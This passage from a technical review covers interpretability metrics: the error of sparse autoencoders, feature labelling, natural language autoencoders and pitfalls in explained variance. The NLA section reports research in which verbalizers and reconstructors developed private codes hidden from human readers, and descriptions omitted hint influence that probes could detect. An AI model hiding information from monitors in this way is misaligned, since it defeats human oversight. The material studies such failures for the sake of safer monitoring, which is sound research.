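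### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The amount of variance that neither the SAE nor the linear regression explains is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(a,\; \hat a + b^{*}a\big)$$

where b*a is the regression's prediction of the error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this amount stayed about the same as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active features per activation was fixed. Larger SAEs had smaller errors, but a smaller share of those errors was linear, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. In some other layers, the nonlinear amount fell slightly.

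Engels and colleagues then extended both trends to dictionaries larger than any they had tested, with a flat line for the nonlinear part and a power law with a floor for the total. The floor was above the flat line, so the total splits into three parts. The following figures are invented to show how the split works:

| Share of variance | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | Unlimited dictionary |
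|---|---|---|---|
| Total unexplained | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Absent features | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Linear error | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Nonlinear error | 15% | 15% | 15% |

"Absent features" are the part of the error that a larger dictionary would remove. "Linear error" is the part that a linear function of the activation can predict but that would remain at any dictionary size. In this example, the regression explains half of the smaller SAE's error, 40% of the larger SAE's error, and a quarter of the error that an SAE of unlimited size would leave.

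Three tests examined whether the linear and nonlinear parts really differ. In these tests, "linear" means everything the regression predicts, including absent features.

1. The size of the nonlinear part was harder to predict from the activation than the size of the linear part, across 329 SAEs. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features.
2. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error, choosing an SAE for which the two parts were about equally large. The new SAE left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part. Labels for the features of the linear part were also about five percentage points more accurate.
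3. They added each part back to the reconstruction and measured the model's loss. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part matters to the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

The differences in the second test are small and come from a single SAE's errors. They are better evidence that the parts differ in degree than that they differ in kind.

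### What causes the nonlinear error

To explain the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense remainder. An SAE's error then has three sources: features it hasn't learned, the dense remainder, and mistakes it introduces in the features it has learned. They conjecture that the linear part of the error comes mostly from the first two sources and the nonlinear part mostly from the third.

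Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the method was tested on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions. Noise added to the activations imitated a dense remainder, and noise added to the reconstructions imitated the SAE's mistakes. The method's estimates of the two sources correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, even without noise. It therefore depends on real activations resembling an SAE's reconstructions, and researchers use SAEs partly to find out whether they do.

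If the nonlinear error came mainly from the encoder choosing the wrong strengths, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and used a slower search to find better strengths for each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. The mistakes could instead be in the learned directions, or the conjecture could be wrong.

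Outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of it, but this figure is less informative than it looks because the error is calculated from the reconstruction.

### How well labels predict features

An SAE's explained variance measures how well all its features together reconstruct the activations, whether or not anyone has interpreted those features. In *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), an SAE on GPT-2 small explained 99.7% of the variance in activations, but the 15 features that Munigety had identified with particular people's names explained only 31%. All the sentences followed one template, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which partly explains why the 99.7% is so high. With all 15 features switched off, the model was still correct on 98% of the prompts.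 The features that responded most selectively to one name also tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56).

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 short excerpts in which a feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and asked for a description. A second model then used the description in one of several tests:

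- *Simulation*: predict how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation with the true strengths.
- *Detection*: decide which excerpts activate the feature.
- *Fuzzing*: decide whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate it.

People also rated the descriptions of 81 features. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

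The scores also depend on how the labels are produced. Labels based only on the most strongly activating excerpts were more specific but missed many weaker cases. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices about the labelling pipeline are the main source of variance in scores. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes skipping the descriptions and testing directly whether a feature's examples resemble one another.

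A high detection score can also go with a very low explained variance, because tests usually contain about as many active as inactive excerpts, while real features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 32 of every 32,768 tokens. A label correctly flags 90% of those tokens, and we vary how often it correctly leaves the others unflagged (its specificity):

| Specificity | Accuracy on a balanced test | Flagged tokens that are active | Variance explained |
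|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 8% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 47% | 42% |
| 99.99% | 95% | 90% | 81% |

The last column is the R² for whether the feature is active. The last three labels score almost the same on the balanced test, even though one explains more than ten times as much variance as another. Paulo and Belrose found an average specificity of about 80% for their labels.

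### Replacing a layer with its labels

Paulo and Belrose tested how much of a layer's function is preserved when only the feature labels are available. They used a *transcoder* on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. A transcoder is built like an SAE but predicts a block's output from its input. This one had 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. For each feature, Llama 3 8B used the label and the text to estimate how strongly the feature should activate, from 0 to 10. The decoder then turned these estimates into an output for the layer. For 10,000 prompts, this took 327 million estimates.

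When all the features were simulated, the model's loss was only slightly lower than when the block's output was set to zero. The result was similar for an SAE. The labels therefore had a completeness close to zero if we use the zeroed output as the naive rule in the score. With its computed features, however, the transcoder kept the model performing about as well as a copy trained on 25% of the data.

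The main problem was false positives. At a specificity of 99%, the simulator would activate about 320 wrong features, ten times the number that should be active. Paulo and Belrose rescaled each feature's estimates to match its usual distribution of strengths, which removed many false positives but also many correct activations. When they used a better estimate of that distribution, the results improved enough to beat the zeroed output.

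The experiment used one layer of a small model, one-sentence labels and an 8-billion-parameter simulator, so its result isn't an upper limit on what labels can do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did much better with descriptions written by AI agents that could run experiments. They studied individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model. They switched off a neuron, then replaced its activity with a simulation based on its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

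These figures measure different things. Tigges and colleagues replaced one neuron at a time while the rest of the model ran normally. Paulo and Belrose replaced thousands of features at once, so the errors from each replacement could add up. Neither result is a share of variance, but natural language autoencoders do provide one. They describe a whole activation in words instead of labelling its features separately.

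### Random dictionaries

A high explained variance is also weak evidence that the dictionary contains the features the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations with known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features.

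When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features (one found 3 out of 3,200). The TopK SAE found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Rare features add little to the total variance, so missing them only slightly reduces the share an SAE explains.

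Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with versions whose training was restricted. With about 160 active features, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. A version with random, fixed feature directions and a trained encoder explained 58%, and one with a random, fixed encoder and trained directions explained 60%. A "soft-frozen" version, whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points, explained 79%.

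The soft-frozen version also did nearly as well as the ordinary one on other tests. In another SAE design, the soft-frozen version's labels were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for the ordinary version's. Korznikov and colleagues report similarly small gaps between baselines and ordinary SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 at finding concepts with a single feature, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 at changing one fact without affecting others, compared with 0.72.

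However, the "soft-frozen" directions are far from random, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction can meet that limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with another direction that lowers the training loss, whereas two random directions among Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen directions, which are a cleaner comparison, left 42% of the variance unexplained. The trained SAE left 15%, so training the directions removed almost two-thirds of the remaining error. Explained variance does partly reflect what training achieves, but random directions can account for more than half of it.

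A stricter control also replaces the trained network with an untrained one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs explained about the same share of variance in an untrained Pythia model as in the trained one. The paper had calculated that an SAE could explain at most 6.35% of the variance if the untrained model's activations followed a Gaussian distribution, and it concludes from the result that training doesn't make activations more regular. One likely reason is that even an untrained network gives each word its own list of numbers, so its activations reflect regularities in the text.

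Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list SAEs among several methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics made a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs of people. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative, such as an untrained network.

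SAEBench, a test suite that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, found that ordinary SAEs with better scores on proxies such as explained variance did not reliably perform better on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary must also work on its own, had slightly worse proxy scores than other designs but were clearly better at separating concepts, so a developer who chose SAEs by explained variance alone would have rejected them.

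### Returning to neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published online in 2024) compared random samples of SAE features and neurons from one of Anthropic's models and found the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons, which often responded to several unrelated things. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues also found that labels for SAE features scored higher than labels for neurons.

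*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle, so its effect is the same even though the questions seem unrelated. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

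Neurons have an advantage for measuring coverage because they reconstruct their block's output with no error. That output is the sum of each neuron's activation times a fixed vector, plus a constant. The lack of error is guaranteed by construction, as it was for Steerling-8B's logits, and it applies only to the blocks that contain neurons, not to the model's attention layers. Coverage then depends on how many neurons matter and how well people can describe them.

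Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this count left out a group of neurons that is always active. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. The same post tested 23 models with the same limit on the loss and found that larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. A description of one prediction in the largest model could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of labels, and small errors in each could add up as they did in Paulo and Belrose's experiment.

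## Plain-language descriptions of a model's activations

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few short pieces of English, rather than labelling features one by one, and then rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Measuring the reconstruction's explained variance is an unusually direct way to estimate how much of a language model's internal state can be put into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

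### How the round trip works

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target model (the one whose activations researchers want to describe). The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear formula turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Training goes as follows:

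1. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. So Claude Opus 4.5 first reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to estimate the activations from the lists. This "warm start" typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.
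2. The verbalizer then describes new activations, and the reconstructor estimates each activation from its description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small squared error. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start.
4. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

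The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6–0.8. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the NLA's FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 processors. Researchers may not need to repeat this training for every version of a model, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little explained variance when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on.

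Squared error doesn't reward text for being true or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the FVE rose.

### What the FVE measures

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to a length of 1 before computing the FVE, which is again one minus the squared error of the reconstructions divided by the variance of the activations. Rescaling stops a few very long activations from dominating the total, but it also means that an NLA's FVE is not comparable with an SAE's explained variance on raw activations.

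The FVE isn't comparable with a cosine similarity either. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed a similar method for Qwen3-8B with 128-token descriptions, and reported a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between original and reconstruction. If both vectors have length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The variance is 1 − m², where m is the length of the average activation, so the FVE would be 0.6 if m were 0 but 0.375 if m were 0.6.

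An FVE of 0.7 means that the description conveys 70% of the variance *to this reconstructor*, which has learned a great deal about language and the target model. If the verbalizer copied out the input text, the reconstructor could recompute the activation almost exactly, because it contains the target's own early layers. The FVE would be close to 1, but a person reading the description would learn no more about the activation than they would from the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found sentences from the input in some descriptions, but complete copying was impossible because they trained on texts longer than the maximum description length.

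A vaguer description works similarly. Given "a chronicle of Korean court politics, halfway through a book title", the reconstructor can fill in much of what usually goes with such a text. A person may fully understand the same words but can't turn them into thousands of numbers, so the 70% doesn't measure what people learn from the description.

A person could also misunderstand descriptions that the reconstructor uses correctly. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the FVE can't rule this out. For example, if we swapped "cat" and "dog" in every description and taught the reconstructor to swap them back, the FVE would stay the same, but people would draw the wrong conclusion from every description that mentions either animal.

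### Rewriting the descriptions

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could develop a code of this kind on their own, perhaps one based on punctuation or paragraph order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training.

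Two other rewrites caused a much larger loss. One summarized the description in two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Both removed information as well as changing the wording, so the loss is not clear evidence of a code.

Contradictory claims may help the reconstructor because they can share part of the correct answer. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The input stated a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered three different names, with the surnames Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. All three are wrong, but each contains "ell", as Grizzell does. Editing the description for consistency would remove at least two of these names, and with them a clue that the reconstructor may have been using.

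Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, repeated part of the test on a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the score depends on the general topic. Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial texts with known facts. Private codes appeared in all five standard runs, with the verbalizer using false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

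The evidence for codes in NLAs of real language models is weaker. Denamganaï gave descriptions from the Qwen NLA to the reconstructor of a Gemma NLA, which matched them with true statements about the conversation at least as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. In the reverse test, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's, but only when the statements kept their original wording.

### True and false claims

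Even if the words have their ordinary meaning, the claims may be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims about the input text in the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), therefore advises people to read the descriptions for themes and to confirm any finding by other methods.

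Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. In the table, "topic questions" is how accurately a language model answered questions about the input from the description alone, and "continuation" is how often it picked the true continuation from ten candidates.

| Target model | Topic questions | Continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the input |
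|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column probably overstates the number of errors, because the input may not support a claim about what the model expects to come next even when the claim is correct. This stricter definition may also partly explain why Lek and colleagues saw an increase where the original study did not. Both studies found that descriptions full of unsupported details can still contain a lot of usable information.

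In the deletion test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed one claim at a time and measured how much the squared error rose, to see whether true claims contribute more to the FVE. Removing true claims raised the error more than removing false ones, and removing false but relevant claims raised it more than removing unrelated ones. These differences held on average but were too noisy to use for checking individual claims. This may be partly because deletion measures only a claim's unique contribution. If the rest of the description implies a true claim, removing that claim raises the error only slightly, just as a concept that overlaps with others adds little when it enters a regression last.

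Dingeto instead replaced each claim with a false alternative. The replacement lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because a control test succeeded only 28% of the time at detecting a topic known to be in the activation. Linear probes (simple formulas fitted to the activations) were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic, so the activations may not have contained many of the details that the verbalizer made up.

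The starting point of training also matters. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, used implausible statements for the warm start. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as accurately as an ordinary one (Denamganaï gives the FVEs as 0.68 and 0.70), although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even for the ordinary NLA, a language model judged only 7.6% of claims plausible.

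In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text only has to *identify* an activation for reconstruction to work, and a false description can do that. Chalnev's results fit this well. The reconstructions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet when the input was about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

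Denamganaï tested how well an NLA's description identifies a conversation and how well it conveys the details. A language model read the description and had to pick a true statement about the conversation from a list. It did well when the other statements came from different conversations. When they were copies of the true statement with one or two claims altered, it ranked the true statement above 61.5% of them for Qwen, compared with 56.3% when it read the description of an unrelated conversation. That difference is 12% of the possible improvement over the unrelated description. The figure was about 25% for Gemma, and 92–100% for a language model that read the conversation itself. Each description covered a single token near the end of the conversation, so the activation may not have contained some of the missing details.

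All these tests concern claims about the input, but a claim about what the model is planning needs a different check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then switched its rhyme to "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something that affects the output. In a similar experiment, they changed a description so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and the model chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but point out that it could encode the instructions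 or a tendency towards certain answers instead of a belief about the reward.

### FVE and usefulness

Within a training run, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. This pattern did not hold across models, as the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training but did best on four of the five evaluations.

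The researchers warn that the comparison was not controlled, because the target models and the amount of training differed. Even a controlled comparison of FVE would probably not rank different models reliably, because each FVE is a fraction of a different model's variance, and a more capable verbalizer may write more useful descriptions for the same squared error.

The FVE can also keep rising within a single training run while the descriptions become less useful in some ways. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Reconstruction improved throughout, and all their evaluation scores improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the model had learned to hide, but got worse at mentioning how the model might have solved a maths problem or when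 a book was written. More training may replace a detail that contributes little to the reconstruction with one that contributes more, even if people would prefer the first.

Reading the input was enough to solve most of the original evaluations, so they don't show what an NLA adds. Bazzani and Mossing therefore chose facts that Qwen3-8B is bad at reporting, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost every way of asking, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the essay. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone. In another test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

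### The 20–40% left out

Some of the remaining variance is unexplained only because training stopped. The FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so a longer run would probably have reduced the residual, at least for a while.

Some of the residual is information that the verbalizer leaves out. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B problems such as "4 × 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. For problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe found the first digit every time, but only 52% of the descriptions included that digit, and none gave the full answer. Probes also identified whether a text was in English far better than the descriptions did (99.5% against 50.7%). The verbalizer had been trained only on English, and adding other languages raised the descriptions' score to 78.5%, so more of this information could be put into words.

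Denamganaï found a more worrying omission. The Qwen and Gemma models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and the hint sometimes changed the answer. A linear probe partly distinguished these cases from the others, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.87, but none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint. Such information may account for very little of the variance, in which case omitting it would barely lower the FVE.

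Activations may also contain information that no verbalizer could express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that can't report its hidden trigger, though other methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the 20–40% such information might account for.

Finally, part of the residual may come from the way the score works. Lek and colleagues show that squared error ignores some of what a description conveys. Let μ be the average of all the activations that fit a given description. If activations and guesses both have a length of 1, the smallest expected squared error is

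$$2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

so only the average matters. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to "left or right" rules out half of the possibilities, but the average is zero both before and after, so the best guess is no more accurate. The description has conveyed something that the FVE doesn't count.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise using the description. If the noisy copy is between "up" and "right", a description that rules out "up" now helps. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer writing defects.

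Bazzani and Mossing instead gave their verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of those at earlier tokens, and used a language model to reward true claims during the last 50 steps of training. The descriptions became considerably more accurate and did better on most evaluations. When the reward applied throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague, hedged descriptions.

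## Why unexplained variance cannot simply be given a name

Natural language autoencoders leave 20–40% of the variance in activations unexplained. This residual contains everything that the concepts and the formula together fail to predict, so we can't assume it is whatever words can't express. People make the same mistake about judges, wages and brain recordings when they reason that their concepts explain 40% of the variance, so the other 60% is X. Some of the residual is usually noise in the target, which a noise ceiling can estimate. Even when the target contains no noise and no concept is missing from the list, the wrong formula can leave all of the variance unexplained.

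### A formula with the wrong shape

Suppose people like a chatbot's answer if its tone matches the question's, and dislike it otherwise. Half of the questions and half of the answers are formal, and the tone of the answer is independent of the tone of the question.

| | Formal answer | Casual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal question | like | dislike |
| Casual question | dislike | like |

People like half of the formal answers and half of the casual ones, so the answer's tone alone doesn't predict what they like. Neither does the question's tone alone. A linear regression on both concepts has an R² of 0, although the two tones together determine what people like. Someone who saw only the regression might conclude that people's taste depends on something else entirely.

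Apart from swapping "like" and "dislike", this is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes/no concepts, which is true when exactly one of them is true. With each concept written as 0 or 1,

$$\text{XOR}(c_1,c_2) = c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$$

The linear regression fails because it has no product term. Adding a column for c₁c₂ raises R² from 0 to 1 without adding a concept. The R² of 0 also depends on how common each concept is. If only 30% of the questions and 30% of the answers were formal, the linear regression would have an R² of 0.28 for the same taste.

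In Debot and Marra's XOR example, a bypass makes up for the missing product term. One bypass number can represent "c₁ but not c₂" and another "c₂ but not c₁", and a linear final step then adds them to get the outcome. A researcher who examined this bypass would find two unnamed features that together predict the outcome perfectly, although neither is a new concept.

One way to check the formula is to fit a more flexible method, such as an ensemble of decision trees, to the same concept scores. Rounding the scores of yes/no concepts first prevents this method from exploiting leakage. If the held-out R² rises, at least some of the variance was unexplained because the formula was wrong. The formula could still be wrong even if R² doesn't rise, because twenty concepts form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a small dataset may not show which of them matter.

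### Noise in the concept scores

Errors in scoring the concepts also add to the residual and can make an irrelevant variable look like the missing concept. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data for 120 summer days. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths had a correlation of 0.49 because both rise in hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a *reliability* of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance came from true differences in temperature and the rest was error. In 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation, ice cream sales seemed to predict deaths even after controlling for the heat ratings.

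The size of the false effect follows from a few correlations. Suppose students' vocabulary has a correlation of ρ = 0.6 with their essay grades, so that perfect vocabulary scores would explain 36% of the variance. If raters score vocabulary with a reliability of α = 0.7, their scores explain only

$$\alpha\rho^2 = 0.7\times0.36 = 0.252$$

The other 10.8 percentage points go into the residual, even though vocabulary is on the list.

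Now add the number of books in each student's home. It has a correlation of δ = 0.6 with vocabulary and no effect of its own on the grade. Its correlation with the grade is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Its correlation with the vocabulary *scores* is 0.6 × √0.7, or about 0.502, which is also the correlation between those scores and the grade. The formula for a regression on two concepts gives

$$R^2 = \frac{0.252+0.36^2-2\times0.252\times0.36}{1-0.252} = 0.268$$

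The books appear to add 0.016. In general, the false gain is

$$\frac{\rho^2\delta^2(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\alpha\delta^2}$$

which is zero only if the scores are perfect (α = 1) or one of the two correlations is zero. Students with the same vocabulary score still differ in their true vocabulary, and the number of books helps to predict those differences. An analyst who didn't know this might conclude that teachers reward a bookish family background.

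A gain of 0.016 is small, but a large study will detect it. With 100 essays, a standard significance test would usually miss it, and with 1,000 it would almost always find it. Larger samples therefore make the mistake more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test reports a separate effect when there is none, assuming that both variables are equally reliable. The rate should be 5%:

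| Cases | Both correlations (ρ and δ) | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Two noisy scores of a single concept can even look like two separate concepts. If both scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the concept correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, then with 300 cases there is a more than 65% chance that each score will appear to contribute something the other does not.

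The same problem may affect the mug-shot study, where 63% of what the network explained about judges' decisions seemed to be new. Part of that 63% may come from known features such as attractiveness and skin tone, if the network measured them more accurately than the raters did.

Researchers can correct for the noise if they know the reliability. A structural equation model treats the true concept as an unobserved variable and each score as the concept plus error. With several scores per case, the data show how large the error is. With only one, researchers have to assume a reliability, and Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of values. For the books in the example, this gives:

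| Assumed reliability of the vocabulary scores | Apparent gain in R² from books |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correction) | 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 0.003 |
| 0.7 (the true value) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.006, with books now seeming to *lower* grades |

Some extra concepts still improve predictions after the correction. Westfall and Yarkoni analysed data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they engaged in 60 kinds of behaviour. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of each trait seemed to contribute separately to predicting many behaviours, but after the correction they almost never did. Honesty-humility, a trait only one questionnaire measures, still improved predictions of some behaviours.

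The correction also assumes that the scores measure the right thing. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* cites Borsboom and Mellenbergh's objection that correcting for error presupposes a valid measure, when validity is often the point in dispute. If raters consistently mistake long essays for essays with a rich vocabulary, their scores will be highly reliable, but the corrected figure for vocabulary will actually describe the effect of length.

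### Missing concepts that overlap with named ones

Even when a concept really is missing, the residual doesn't show how much it matters. Suppose the target is ψₖk + ψᵤu + noise, where k is a named concept and u an unnamed one. Both have a variance of 1, their correlation is r, and the noise has a variance of σ². A regression on k alone gives it the weight

$$\varphi = \psi_k + r\,\psi_u$$

because k also predicts part of u. The variance of the target then splits into

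$$\underbrace{\psi_k^2 + 2r\psi_k\psi_u + r^2\psi_u^2}_{\text{explained by } k\;(=\varphi^2)} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-r^2)\psi_u^2 + \sigma^2}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, derive this split for any number of concepts with normal distributions. They informally call the first term the "known-knowns", the next two the "known-unknowns", and (1 − r²)ψᵤ² the "unknown-unknowns". They also show how accurately the named concepts can predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the target is above its average:

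$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\text{explained}}{\text{unexplained}}}$$

In the next table, both concepts have a direct effect of 0.5 and the noise has a variance of 0.5.

| Correlation r | Weight on k | Explained by k | Unexplained, due to u | Noise | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 49% | 75% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
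| −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 6% | 58% |

The direct effects are the same in every row, yet the R² of the named concept ranges from 6% to 49%. When the correlation is positive, the named concept's R² includes much of the missing concept's effect. When it is negative, the two effects partly cancel, and the named concept looks almost useless. Even if we knew that u was the only missing concept, calling the whole residual "u" would be wrong in every row, because most of the residual is noise.

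Parisini and colleagues call a missing concept "frustrating" if its relationships with two named concepts contradict the relationship between those two. For example, a traveller on the Earth's surface who moves towards the North Pole moves away from the South Pole. Going deep underground shortens the distance to both poles, which makes no sense to somebody without a concept of depth.

In 600 simulated datasets, concept bottleneck models were less accurate, and scored the named concepts less accurately, when the missing concept worked against the named ones than when it reinforced them. Networks without a concept layer did about equally well in both situations, so the task itself was no harder.

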